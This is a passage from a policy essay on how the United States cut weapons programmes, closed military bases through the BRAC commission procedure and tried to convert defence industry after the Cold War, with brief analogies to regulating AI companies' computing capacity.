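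A legal limit on computing capacity would probably exempt some military and intelligence work. Once Congress had exempted the war account, legislators had a reason to move ordinary spending into it. AI companies could similarly classify commercial work as military, because they already supply the Pentagon with the same models that they sell to everyone else.

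## Cancelling weapons and closing production lines

Legislators can cut the total defence budget without specifying which towns will lose work, but cancelling a bomber takes work from particular towns, and the bomber's makers can prepare for that vote years in advance. By 1999 American companies were building far fewer weapons than in 1985, yet every private factory or shipyard that had assembled military aircraft, warships or armoured vehicles at the end of the Cold War was still open.

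### How a programme acquires its defenders

Political engineering works best on a programme that has already started. Spinney (1990), a Pentagon analyst, described how officials got expensive programmes started by asking Congress for a modest sum in the first year and playing down what would follow, a practice known in the Pentagon as front loading. Their five-year plans assumed that budgets would grow faster than before, running costs would grow slowly, and each weapon would get cheaper as production rose.

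Suppose a military spends $56 billion a year on running its forces and $44 billion on developing and buying weapons. Spinney considered it typical to assume that the total would grow by 7% a year and running costs by 3%, which would leave about $68 billion for weapons in the fifth year. If the total stays at $100 billion instead, only $37 billion is left. A military that started enough programmes to use the $68 billion would then have nearly twice as many as it could afford. The Pentagon's plan for 1983 to 1987 assumed a budget of $401 billion in the last year, but Congress provided $286 billion. The Pentagon cancelled only one major weapon in those years, an anti-aircraft gun that did not work well enough.

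The main contractor hires suppliers while officials are still quoting the early cost estimates. A complex weapon has more parts than a simple one, so the contractor has more subcontracts to place in politically useful districts. By the time the real cost emerges, people in many states depend on the programme.

Officials tend to slow weapons production instead of ending it. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $500 million a year and spends another $50 million on each aircraft. Cutting output from twenty aircraft a year to five raises the cost of each from $75 million to $150 million, but the factory stays open and every supplier keeps some work. According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), the Reagan administration stretched out programmes in this way when its budgets began to fall. The Clinton administration did the same, and revived some programmes that its predecessor had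 tried to end.

Some officials used front loading deliberately. In December 1982 the Navy secretary, John Lehman, said it was "too late" to stop the expansion to 600 ships because the Navy had front-loaded the budget. But Congress later held back the money, and the fleet never reached 600. Spinney also expected these habits to keep the whole defence budget at Cold War levels, but it fell by a third. An aircraft needs thousands of specialised parts, and the firms that make them are scattered across the country, so a long list of suppliers does not prove that anyone spread the work deliberately.

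### Four programmes

| Programme | Planned | Built | Who tried to end or shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-12 attack aircraft | 620 | None | Defence secretary Dick Cheney |
| B-2 stealth bomber | 132 | 21 | House members from both parties, then Cheney and President George H. W. Bush |
| Seawolf submarine | 29 | 3 | Bush and Cheney |
| V-22 transport aircraft | More than 650 | More than 400 | Cheney |

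McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy's carriers, at a fixed price with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. Contractors could afford to lose money on such deals in the 1980s because they made their profits on production. In the spring of 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was going well. Within weeks the companies admitted that they could not finish the work under the ceiling, and they later asked for more money. Cheney refused, saying that nobody could tell him what the aircraft would cost, and the Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown. Much of the programme was secret, which made it hard to campaign for in public, and Cheney did not need a vote in Congress to end it. The companies fought the decision in court until 2014.

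In July 1989 some House members were organising to cancel the B-2 bomber. Northrop, its main contractor, responded by releasing previously classified figures indicating that cancellation would put tens of thousands of jobs at risk in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. Ron Dellums, a left-wing Democrat who opposed the plane, complained that it was being "shopped like a piece of meat". He and John Kasich, a Republican who wanted a smaller deficit, argued together that the bomber cost too much and that the Soviet air defences it was meant to evade mattered less and less.

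Cheney cut the B-2 order to 75 in April 1990, and Bush cut it to 20 in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. Northrop's supporters tried to restart production in 1995, and the House voted by a margin of three to keep money for more bombers, although the Pentagon had not asked for any. Clinton used the money to turn a test aircraft into the twenty-first bomber. Northrop had less political influence than its map of affected districts suggested. If 40,000 jobs were at risk, for example, the average affected district had only about a hundred of them.

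In January 1992 President Bush proposed to stop building Seawolf submarines after the first one, because the Soviet submarines they were designed to hunt were no longer much of a threat. Connecticut's representatives fought to restore the next two, which Electric Boat would build in Groton. The economist Murray Weidenbaum noted that many critics of the Reagan build-up were now defending weapons made in their home states. He wrote in *Key Challenges for U.S. Go Unaddressed* that threatening a local project could turn the most dovish member of Congress into "an instant hawk".

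Supporters of the Seawolf argued that Electric Boat's skilled workers would leave if the yard had no work before the Navy's next submarine was ready. Congress restored the second boat in 1992, and the Clinton administration backed the third mainly to keep the yard going. In *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, Davis (2014) found that legislators had come to rely on this "industrial base" argument more than any other, and concluded that they were usually trying to protect local jobs. The argument had some merit for nuclear submarines, since only two American yards could build them. Even so, the Navy got only three of the 29 Seawolfs it had planned.

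The V-22 takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it every year from 1989 because he thought ordinary helicopters could do the job for less. The Marine Corps wanted it for landing troops from ships. Its allies in Congress included members from Texas, where Bell built part of it, and from the Philadelphia suburbs, where Boeing built the rest. A study ordered by Congress also found that it could be worth its cost. Congress funded the aircraft each year, but Cheney declined to spend the money. In 1992, Congress's auditors ruled that he could not lawfully withhold it. He gave way, and Clinton, who had supported the V-22 in his election campaign, kept it.

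### Whether contracts buy votes

In 1990 the political scientist James Lindsay tested whether local contracts affected House and Senate votes on strategic weapons. Legislators' general political views predicted their votes much better than the amount of work their states or districts had on the weapon, which made only a marginal difference. In *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (1991), Lindsay also followed four programmes, including the Trident submarine and the MX missile, through committees and floor debates, and rejected the common belief that Congress harms the national interest when it intervenes in defence policy.

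In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), Kenneth Mayer studied whether the Pentagon places contracts to win votes in Congress. He examined where the work went and how legislators from those places voted. He found little sign that officials could steer contracts to wavering members, or that contracts changed many votes on major weapons. Legislators still lobbied for local firms and took credit for their contracts.

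Rebecca Thorpe thinks such studies missed the places where contracts matter most. In *The American Warfare State* (Thorpe, 2014), she argues that a defence plant matters more in a district with few other employers than in a large city. Earlier researchers had mostly counted military bases and main contracts, so she mapped the plants of leading defence companies and traced subcontracts through federal records. She compared House votes on defence with a measure that combined the number of defence facilities in each district with how sparsely populated it was. Members from districts that relied heavily on defence work pressed for more military spending, whatever their views on national security.

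Party still mattered a great deal in Thorpe's data. She scored members' support for defence spending from 0 to 1, with Republicans averaging 0.88 and Democrats 0.41. Sparsely populated districts also tend to be conservative, which could make reliance look more important than it is. Thorpe reduces this problem by controlling for population density, but places with hawkish voters may attract defence work in the first place.

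The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Suppose 40 of the 435 House districts rely heavily on a weapon, and their members are each 30 percentage points more likely to support it as a result. That adds 12 votes on average, or less than 3% of the House. A researcher who averaged over all districts could easily miss this effect, but 12 votes is several times the margin in the 1995 vote on the B-2. Recorded votes also don't show bargains that legislators made earlier. If a committee chairman expects to lose a vote on cancelling a submarine, he may keep the submarine in the bill to avoid the vote.

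### The "last supper" and the mergers

In 1993 Defence Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 defence executives to dinner at the Pentagon. Perry showed them a graph indicating that the smaller budget could support fewer companies than there were in the room, and urged them to merge. Norm Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the evening "the last supper". The Pentagon would not choose the survivors. Perry later said he expected some firms to go out of business. "We will stand by and watch it happen," he said, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*.

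The Pentagon offered to reimburse part of the cost of merging companies and closing plants, on the theory that a leaner industry would charge less. Because the closures would eliminate jobs, critics called the payments "payoffs for layoffs". Congress came close to banning them in its spending bill for 1997.

The value of defence mergers rose from about $300 million in 1991 to $14.2 billion in 1993, and in *Merger Mania*, Korb (1996) expected it to pass $20 billion in 1996. But the wave had begun before the dinner. Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business in November 1992, and a Pentagon official told executives that year that mergers were inevitable. Nayantara Hensel, whose research Mullins cites, found that defence mergers followed the general merger market more closely than they followed military spending. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the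 industry would have consolidated even without the Pentagon's approval. Perry's encouragement probably sped up consolidation and helped some mergers get past the antitrust authorities.

The mergers led to few factory closures. In *The Defense Monopoly* (1999), the political scientists Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz found that all eight military aircraft lines, all six private yards for large warships and all five military helicopter lines that existed at the end of the Cold War were still producing. They counted as a production line any privately run facility that built a complete aircraft, ship or armoured vehicle. Lockheed Martin kept aircraft lines open in California, Texas and Georgia, and Northrop Grumman kept all nine of the plants where its predecessors had made aircraft structures. The same companies quickly closed surplus plants in the space business, where they had commercial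 customers.

The count leaves out plants that make parts and ammunition, many of which did close, and a line counts as open even if it builds a handful of aircraft a year. Even so, there was a surplus. *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), also by Sapolsky and Gholz, put the active Army and Marine requirement at about 2,100 tanks, when the country owned 16,000. Reserves, training and wartime losses could account for some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

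Political support kept these lines open after mergers. A merged company could save money by closing a plant, but it could earn more by lobbying for another order. In 1995 the Navy decided to build all its submarines at Electric Boat. Newport News, the rival yard in Virginia, lobbied Congress, which gave it a submarine contract the next year over the Navy's objections. The two yards later shared the work on the Virginia class, with each making parts of every submarine and the two taking turns assembling the submarines.

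The merger subsidy was badly designed to overcome this resistance. Most of the money went to companies, so workers and local officials still had reason to fight a closure. Sapolsky and Gholz proposed a one-time payment to all three groups to give up a surplus plant. The Pentagon was offering its own civilian staff $25,000 to leave. At that rate, paying 10,000 workers at a plant would cost $250 million, far less than a single Seawolf submarine. The companies and the town would need money too, and a worker with no comparable job nearby might want more than $25,000.

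### Consolidation and prices

The five largest contractors increased their share of Pentagon contract spending from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) uses contract records from 1985 to 2001 to examine how this consolidation affected purchasing. The big mergers reduced competition mainly in markets where both companies had been selling, so the paper compares those markets with others that the mergers barely affected.

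Carril and Duggan found that a merger of two firms, each with 10% of a market, raised the share of Pentagon contract money awarded without competition or after a single bid by seven percentage points. It also raised the share in cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a supplier's costs plus a fee, by five points. Yet they found no significant rise in what the Pentagon paid. They infer that the government, as often the only customer, can stop suppliers from exploiting their market position.

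They also compared large weapons programmes run by merging companies with programmes run by others, and found that costs followed similar paths. So the mergers also do not seem to have delivered the savings Perry had hoped for. That would make sense if the merged firms kept their surplus plants. But the comparison could miss a change in prices that affected the whole industry, and the data stop too early to show what happened after two decades with fewer suppliers.

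### Easy and hard programmes to stop

In *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*, Gholz and Sapolsky argue that factories closed more often during the Cold War than after it. Curtiss-Wright was the country's second-largest manufacturer in 1945, but the Air Force and Navy tired of its demands and gave it no new main contracts. When the threat was high, legislators deferred to officers about which weapons the country needed. They conclude that the Soviet collapse weakened this deference, because a poor choice of weapon no longer seemed dangerous and Congress could treat orders as a way to protect jobs.

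The B-2 and the Seawolf complicate their argument, since both lost most of their orders because the Soviet threat had gone. A lower threat seems to make it easier to buy fewer weapons but harder to close the last factory that makes them. Closing the yard would have left Groton with nothing, but Congress could satisfy the town by buying two more submarines, at a very high price for each.

The stage of a programme mattered too. The A-12 had no finished aircraft and no established production line, and its contractors had broken their own promises on cost. The V-22 was also still in development, but a military service supported it, as did a few legislators for whom it was a leading local issue. A service's support helped because legislators could then defend local jobs as a military need. A service's opposition was not enough to close a yard, as the Navy found at Newport News.

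Jobs concentrated in one place produced more determined defenders than the same number of jobs spread thinly. A contractor that places work in 383 congressional districts gains many mild supporters, but it also needs a few members of Congress who will make the programme their main cause. Spreading the work helps most when those members need colleagues to join them, and helps less against a president who wants to end the programme.

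The outcome also depended partly on the rules about who had to act. Cheney could end the A-12 when its contractors defaulted, but he could not make Congress stop funding the V-22. In 2009 Barack Obama threatened to veto a defence bill that paid for more F-22 fighters, and the Senate voted to stop buying them. In *How to Undermine Military Reform*, Wheeler and Sprey called the vote a "rare defeat" for the defenders of local spending. Lockheed Martin, which made the F-22, had less reason to fight the decision because it also had a much larger order for another fighter, the F-35.

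The first private production lines closed more than twenty years after the Cold War ended. In *End of the Line*, Sapolsky and Gholz named the Avondale shipyard in New Orleans as the first to close and said Boeing's C-17 transport line in California was due to follow in 2015. They also expected Boeing's two fighter lines in St Louis to run out of orders by 2018, but new orders kept both open into the 2020s.

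## Closing military bases by commission

While arms companies kept nearly all their production lines open through the 1990s, the Pentagon closed almost a hundred major bases in the United States. Bases had defenders in Congress too, who had blocked every major closure for a decade. Congress overcame this opposition with a procedure called Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC. An independent commission lists the bases to close, and the whole list takes effect unless Congress votes to reject it.

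### Why closures stopped after 1977

Until the mid-1970s, the defence secretary could close bases without the consent of Congress. Robert McNamara announced 95 closures on a single day in November 1964, two weeks after a presidential election. *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (Twight, 1989) reports that legislators in those years protested at hearings and the Pentagon closed the bases anyway. Congress tried to impose a 120-day delay in 1965, but President Johnson vetoed it, and Congress settled for 30 days.

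The dispute resumed as the Vietnam War ended. The Pentagon announced 274 closures and reductions in April 1973 and named another 147 candidates in 1976. That September, Gerald Ford signed a law much like one he had vetoed two months earlier, and Congress made the law permanent in 1977.

The law allowed the Pentagon to close a base only after it had publicly named the base as a candidate, studied the environmental effects of closing it, which took at least a year, and sent Congress a detailed justification. Each step gave the base's supporters time to organise. They could challenge the environmental study in court, and their representatives could block money for the buildings that departing units would need elsewhere. Lawrence Korb, speaking for the Pentagon in 1985, called the law "the functional equivalent of giving Congress a veto". No major base closed between 1977 and 1988.

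Loring Air Force Base in Maine shows how legislators protected bases. In 1976 the Air Force proposed to cut it by 83%. Maine's legislators, led by Senator Edmund Muskie, helped push through that year's law and later threatened another that would protect Loring by name. In the early 1980s they persuaded Congress to pay for new buildings there that the Pentagon did not want. By 1985 Korb had given up on closing the base because the new construction had made it pointless. When the Air Force later suggested closing Mather, a base in California, Congress banned the Air Force from spending money even to study the idea.

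Legislators also had reasons to distrust the Pentagon. When Congress asked for budget cuts in 1986, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, offered to close three bases, each in the district of a prominent Democrat. In 1970 the Air Force had moved its communications headquarters from Illinois to Missouri on grounds of efficiency, and four years later it gave the same reason for wanting to move the headquarters back. By the late 1980s most members of Congress accepted that the country had too many bases. But they would not let the Pentagon choose which ones to close, because they did not trust it, and if Congress made the choice, each member would defend the bases in his own district.

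### The BRAC procedure

Dick Armey, a Republican representative from Texas, proposed in 1987 that a commission choose which bases to close, and a version of his proposal became law in October 1988. The first commission worked largely in secret. A New Jersey representative complained that none of its members or staff had visited Fort Dix, an Army base in his state, before recommending that most of the base's training move elsewhere. Congress rewrote the rules in 1990, and the next four rounds of closures followed the new rules.

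A round begins with a plan for the size of the future armed forces and published criteria for comparing bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* lists the eight criteria used in 2005. Four concern military value, which includes a base's land and airspace and its room for extra troops in a war. The others are likely savings, the effect on the local economy, the ability of nearby towns to support the forces, and environmental effects. Military value takes priority, and no round has had a target for savings.

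The defence secretary then sends the commission a list of bases to close or "realign", which usually means moving some of their units or work elsewhere. Each service proposes which of its own bases to list. The service secretaries wanted similar cuts over the rounds of the 1990s, so they took turns making the largest. Stephen Schwalbe reports in *An Exposé on Base Realignment and Closure Commissions* that the Air Force lost the most bases in 1991, the Navy in 1993 and the Army in 1995.

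The president nominates the commissioners after consulting the leaders of Congress, and the Senate confirms them. They have about four months to examine the list, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks the Pentagon's data. In 1991 the commission held 29 public hearings, and at least one member visited every base on the list. Commissioners can remove bases from the list or add others if they find that the Pentagon departed substantially from the criteria or the force plan.

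Lobbying could influence the commissioners. In 1993 the Air Force wanted to close McGuire, a base in New Jersey, and keep Plattsburgh in New York. New Jersey's legislators campaigned against this, and the commission closed Plattsburgh instead. Its chairman, Jim Courter, had represented New Jersey in the House. Schwalbe cites a critical study by Richard Bernardi, who was not entirely neutral either, since he taught at New York's state university.

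The president can approve the commission's whole list or return it with objections, but he cannot remove individual bases. If he never approves a list, the round ends. Once he sends an approved list to Congress, legislators have 45 days to pass a joint resolution rejecting all of it. If they do not, the Pentagon must start the closures within two years and finish them within six. Congress also set up a special account to pay for the work, which made it harder for a base's supporters to block a closure by withholding money for one building.

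### Why the default mattered

Under the 1977 law, the Pentagon had to get a closure through every stage, so a base's defenders could stop it at any one of them. BRAC shifted the burden to the defenders, because the bases closed unless Congress acted to stop them.

The 1991 list included major closures in 24 of the 435 House districts. With every member voting, opponents needed 218 House votes to reject the list, so at least 194 had to come from members who were not losing a major base. They also needed a majority in the Senate. The president had already approved the list and would probably veto their resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House, so opponents would then need at least 266 votes from members who were not losing a major base.

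Members who were not losing a base had little reason to help those who were, because rejecting the list would put every base in doubt again, including their own. The all-or-nothing rule also made it harder to trade votes. Under the old system, a member from Maine could vote to protect Fort Dix in return for a New Jersey member's vote to protect Loring. Under BRAC, neither could save the other's base without blocking every closure and losing the savings.

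The vote still let the losing members show their constituents that they had fought. Frank Tejeda, who represented San Antonio, described his speech against the 1995 list as something like a "primal scream" and admitted that his protest was probably fruitless.

Timing also helped, because legislators approved the procedure before they knew which bases would close. The House passed the 1988 law by 370 votes to 31, though many who voted for it would have opposed a bill to close a base in their own district.

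### Five rounds of closures

| Round | Major closures | Yearly savings expected at the time | Vote on rejecting the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | $0.7 billion | House, 43 for and 381 against |
| 1991 | 26 | $1.5 billion | House, 60 for and 364 against |
| 1993 | 28 | $2.3 billion | Senate, 12 for and 83 against |
| 1995 | 27 | $1.6 billion | House, 75 for and 343 against |
| 2005 | 24 | $4.2 billion | House, 85 for and 324 against |

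The commissions also closed many small sites, such as reserve centres, so some published totals are much higher. The 1988 commission recommended 86 closures of all sizes. On average, each round removed about 5% of the Pentagon's infrastructure, measured by replacement cost. The first four rounds therefore removed roughly a fifth, while the number of active troops fell by a third. Although the procedure worked, the military ended up with more infrastructure per soldier than before.

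Closing a base costs money at first, because the military has to move units, put up buildings for them elsewhere and clean up polluted land. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) puts the cost of all five rounds at $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. The 2005 round accounted for about $35 billion of that. The Department of Defense's *Army Base Realignment and Closure* estimates that the Army alone still needs $2.3 billion to clean up land it gave up in the first four rounds.

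The savings are much less certain than the costs. The Pentagon says the five rounds save $12 billion a year, and *Base Instincts* (2025), by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, estimates $13.8 billion after adjusting for inflation and clean-up. But Government Executive's *GAO questions base closure savings* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had only estimates and no data on actual savings. In 2022 the GAO concluded that the old estimates were probably no longer valid, and the Pentagon admitted that it lacked complete records of how it had calculated them.

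The closures probably still saved money. Savings of $12 billion a year would cover the $64.5 billion cost in five to six years. If the true savings were half that, it would take about eleven years.

### How members voted when they lost a base

A second paper, Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures*, compared the votes of members who were losing a major base with those of all other members.

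| Vote | Members losing a major base who supported the list | Other members who supported the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, on the 1988 list | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| 1991 | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| 1995 | 61.9% | 83.1% |

Losing a base made a member much more likely to vote against the list, as Olson's theory would suggest. But over the three votes, 37 of the 61 members who lost one still voted to let the closures go ahead. This is surprising, because the resolutions were bound to fail and a vote against the list would have been an easy way to please the voters at home. Some members may have thought they had done enough by fighting hard before the commission.

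In 1991, among House members who were not losing a major base, 15.8% of Democrats voted to reject the list, compared with 7.6% of Republicans. Democrats complained that 17 of the 24 districts with major closures were theirs. But they held about three-fifths of House seats, so their proportional share would have been about 15.

Membership of the House Armed Services Committee made almost no difference to how members voted. It had been valuable before BRAC. Twight cites a study of Army and Air Force bases from 1952 to 1974, which found that those without a representative on the military committees were more than twice as likely to close. BRAC may not have removed this advantage entirely. Schwalbe cites research on the 1991 and 1993 rounds which found that a state's seats on the Armed Services, Appropriations and Budget committees were still linked to the results.

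Few members of Congress seem to have lost their seats over a closure. Schwalbe found only three who fought to save a base, ran for the House again and lost. All three lost after the 1991 round, and the next election, in 1992, was bad for incumbents generally. Voters had seen their representatives campaign for the base and could blame the commission. Many towns also recovered better than people had feared.

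### The 1995 depot dispute

The Air Force had five large depots where civilian employees repaired aircraft. Most were running at about half capacity, but the Air Force wanted to keep all five. In June 1995 the commission voted instead to close two, at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio and McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento. About 12,000 civilians at Kelly and 11,000 at McClellan stood to lose their jobs. Texas and California were both important states in the 1996 presidential election.

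Bill Clinton could save the two depots only by sending back the entire list, and congressional leaders warned him not to. Instead, the Pentagon proposed "privatisation in place". The bases would officially close, but private contractors would take over the repair work at the same sites and keep most of the jobs. Clinton then approved the list.

This plan would have defeated much of the purpose of the closures. The Air Force had five depots running at half capacity. Moving all the work to three of them would have raised those to 83% of capacity and let the Air Force stop paying for the other two. Under privatisation in place, the three remaining depots would have stayed half empty. The all-or-nothing rule had kept Clinton from changing the list, but he could still change how the closures were carried out.

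Members of Congress from Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia, where the other three depots were, had expected their depots to get the work. In 1997 they tried to ban contractors from doing it at Kelly or McClellan until those depots were at least 80% full. Clinton threatened a veto, and Congress settled for a competition between private companies and the government depots. In April 1998 someone leaked a memo by the acting Air Force secretary, Whitten Peters. It suggested that the White House wanted Lockheed Martin to bid for the Sacramento work and do it in California. Norman Sisisky, a Democratic representative, told Peters that the memo had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of new closure rounds.

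Lockheed Martin lost the competition to a team from the Utah depot and Boeing, and both bases had closed by 2001. In 1997, 1998 and 1999, Congress still refused the Pentagon's requests for more rounds, partly because of the dispute. Members had given up their power over closures on the understanding that the president would give up his, and many now thought he had cheated. The savings also seemed less urgent because the federal budget had moved into surplus, and the earlier rounds had already closed the most obviously useless bases.

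### The cost of the 2005 round

Congress did authorise one more round, for 2005. By then the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its defence budget was growing. The Pentagon used the round more to reorganise its forces and house 70,000 troops returning from overseas than to shrink. According to GAO's *Military Bases* (2005), the Pentagon sent the commission 222 recommendations, which it expected to cost $24 billion and save about $5.5 billion a year.

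The commission called the Pentagon's forecast of almost $50 billion in net savings over twenty years "vastly overestimated". It objected to how the Pentagon had calculated the savings, many of which came from eliminating jobs at a base even though the service members who held them would move to other jobs and still be paid. It approved a revised list and estimated that the closures and moves would cost $21 billion.

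The 2005 round of base closures and realignments cost $35.1 billion, which was $14.1 billion, or 67%, more than the commission had estimated. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) attributes the increase mainly to construction. Of the 182 final recommendations, 14 accounted for 72% of the increase. GAO also reported that expected savings had fallen to about $3.8 billion a year. At that rate the round would take about nine years to repay its cost, compared with five on the commission's figures.

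Some of the overrun was deliberate. A senior Pentagon official later said that the department had chosen to use the round to replace old buildings, and that the BRAC law had limited Congress's ability to control the cost. A special account that protects closures from local opponents can also make it harder for Congress to limit extra construction.

### The refusal of new rounds up to 2026

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in each of its budgets for 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time. Annual defence laws also barred the Pentagon from spending money even to plan one. As of May 2025, the Pentagon had not asked again, according to the Congressional Research Service.

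The two sides no longer agreed on how many bases were surplus. In 2017 the Pentagon told Congress that about a fifth of its infrastructure was unnecessary, but GAO found its method too inaccurate to support a reasonable estimate. A new method in 2020 showed some spare space in the Army and the Air Force and shortages in the Navy and the Marine Corps. It also showed why totals can mislead. If 14 battalion headquarters on a base each have 20% of their space free, they have room for almost three more battalions on paper, but the base cannot take another battalion because none of the buildings is empty.

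Congress tried a voluntary route in a 2018 law that let governors nominate bases in their own states for closure, with the support of local governments. By April 2019 no governor had done so. A state that volunteers is certain to lose its base and gets only a small share of the savings, so the lack of nominations fits Olson's theory.

In August 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for permission to sell property itself after 14 days' notice, and to rent back the buildings it still needed. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* that the money could pay for missile defence and AI data centres, among other things. Approval would give the Pentagon some of the freedom it had before 1977, without an independent commission to reassure Congress.

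Legislators were still defending much smaller sites. The Army had planned to close 29 museums on its bases to save on upkeep and staff but stopped after Congress ordered a review (Association of Defense Communities, *Army Museum Closure Halted*, 2026). In June, House members drafted a ban on closing or cutting back military hospitals and clinics (Kime, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*, 2026).

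The Pentagon was also planning to expand. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, invited governors to compete for a new base that would house up to 25,000 service members, according to Chu's *Trump Pentagon launches competition for America's next great military base* (2026). Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’* (2026) says it would be the first newly built base in the country since the 1980s.

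### The conditions for success

BRAC worked in the early rounds partly because the Pentagon, which owned the bases, wanted to close those it didn't need. Its budget was shrinking, and money spent on unneeded bases could not go to troops or weapons. Arms contractors, by contrast, preferred to keep their surplus plants and lobby for more orders. AI companies likewise want to keep their data centres, and that would be a serious obstacle to any similar procedure for AI.

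Most legislators also agreed that some bases had to close, so the commission only had to decide which ones. It could compare two air bases using the same criteria and defend its choice in public. Agreement among legislators was strongest while the armed forces were shrinking and the deficit was large. It had weakened by 2005, and by 2020 even the Pentagon's figures showed shortages alongside the surplus.

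The losses in each round were few and widely spread. No list in the 1990s threatened enough districts for their representatives to form a majority against it, and three of the first four lists came out in years without a congressional election. A single list of all 97 major closures from those four rounds would have been riskier because it could have affected more than a fifth of House districts.

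The procedure also depended on trust that nobody would interfere once the list was final. Clinton's plan for the depots damaged that trust without breaking the law. A stricter law could have required the work to leave the site, but a president who wanted to protect jobs in an important state might have found another way to do so.

### Whether BRAC suits anything else

Since the early 1990s, politicians have proposed similar commissions for pensions, Medicare, farm subsidies and railway stations, with little success. Critics of the idea say bases were an unusually easy case. A commission can judge which of two air bases is more useful, but no technical standard can settle whether to cut student grants or public transport. Congress is reluctant to hand such choices to unelected commissioners, and the critics think that reluctance is justified.

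The failure of the 1990s commissions on pensions and Medicare is weak evidence against the BRAC procedure. Congress never let their recommendations become law by default, which allowed legislators to ignore the reports.

Veterans' hospitals are a closer comparison, since they are also government property in particular towns. In 2018 Congress created a commission modelled on BRAC to decide which of them to close, replace or expand. The government published its proposals in March 2022, before the Senate had confirmed any commissioners, so senators could see which hospitals in their states were at risk. That June a bipartisan group of senators said it would not confirm the nominees, and the commission never met.

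## Moving firms, workers and towns into other work

A closed base or weapons line leaves behind buildings, skilled people and a town that needs a new source of income. Conversion means moving them from military to civilian work. A factory can make a different product, a firm can find different customers, a worker can take a different job, and a town can attract a different employer. These changes do not always happen together. A submarine welder from Groton could find work on building sites, for example, without the shipyard moving into civilian work.

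American industry converted quickly after the Second World War because most firms were returning to products they already knew how to make. General Motors was making its prewar cars again within a couple of months. By 1990, however, many arms plants had made only weapons for decades.

### The package of 1993

In March 1993 Bill Clinton announced a five-year plan to soften the effects of the defence cuts. *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (Schmidt 1993), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, put the plan's cost at $19.3 billion. About $5.3 billion was for towns, workers and people leaving the military, and the rest was for technology programmes, most of them in civilian agencies. The budget office expected 1.4 million defence-related jobs to disappear between 1992 and 1998, and Schmidt thought the plan was unlikely to prevent many of the layoffs.

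Workers at private arms companies got very little of the money. In *A Just Transition?*, Powers and Markusen (1999) calculated that about $3.4 billion went to people who had worked directly for the military, and $159 million to retraining and job-search help for workers from arms companies. That $159 million comes to about $114 for each of the 1.4 million jobs the industry lost. The Pentagon, by contrast, offered its own civilian staff $25,000 to leave. Arms workers could also claim unemployment insurance and use the government's general programme for laid-off workers.

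### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The best-known part of the plan was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which had $481 million in its first year. It paid for research on "dual-use" technologies, which have both military and civilian uses. One grant supported a generator for hybrid engines that could power city buses and make tanks harder to detect with heat sensors.

Jay Stowsky's "The Dual-Use Dilemma" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997) describes the rules. Companies had to apply in teams that combined defence firms with commercial firms, or universities with national laboratories. Government experts or other independent reviewers judged the proposals. Each team had to pay at least half the cost and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. Awards ranged from $130,000 to $80 million and averaged about $5.8 million.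 Congress tried to reserve nearly a quarter of the first year's money for particular technologies and projects, but the administration decided to award it by competition.

Clinton called the project "Operation Restore Jobs", but the officials who ran it saw it as a way to get better and cheaper technology for the military. Unions failed to persuade them to favour proposals that kept or created jobs. Most of the technologies were years from production, so the first new jobs were in research rather than on the factory floor.

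After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they required each selection panel to have a majority from the armed services. Congress also wanted a report on the military purpose of every new project before the Pentagon committed any money. The overall project ended in 1996, and a programme with a stronger military focus replaced it.

Its research record was good. A review of 112 projects found that a third had already led to commercial products, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy. A third had also produced something the military used, compared with an estimated 18% for ordinary military research. But the Pentagon's research agency paid for the review, and many companies admitted that the grants had only speeded up investments they were already planning.

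The project lacked defenders partly because its rules worked as intended. The grants were too small and too competitive for any company to depend on them, and legislators could not direct the money to their districts. Labour and peace groups lost interest when few jobs appeared. Stowsky contrasts the project with the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the same Republican Congress expanded. That programme advised small manufacturers from more than 40 centres in over 30 states. A conversion programme may therefore need some political engineering of its own to outlast the government that created it.

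### Why prime contractors rarely converted

In the 1970s and 1980s some members of Congress wanted to make every arms maker draw up a plan for civilian production at its plants, but Congress never passed such a law. Governments that own their arms factories can order them to make civilian goods, as the Soviet Union and China did, but the United States could only offer private companies incentives.

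AM General's plant in South Bend, Indiana, which made the Humvee, a military vehicle, did change. The Labor Department gave a local agency $500,000 to help the company and its suppliers retrain workers and reorganise production. *Responses to Defense Cutbacks* (Visher, McCanne and Kogan, 1997) reports that costs and defects fell, commercial sales rose and the company avoided a planned layoff of 400 people. The grant was probably not the only cause, because AM General was already selling a civilian version, the Hummer. Few other weapons had a civilian version.

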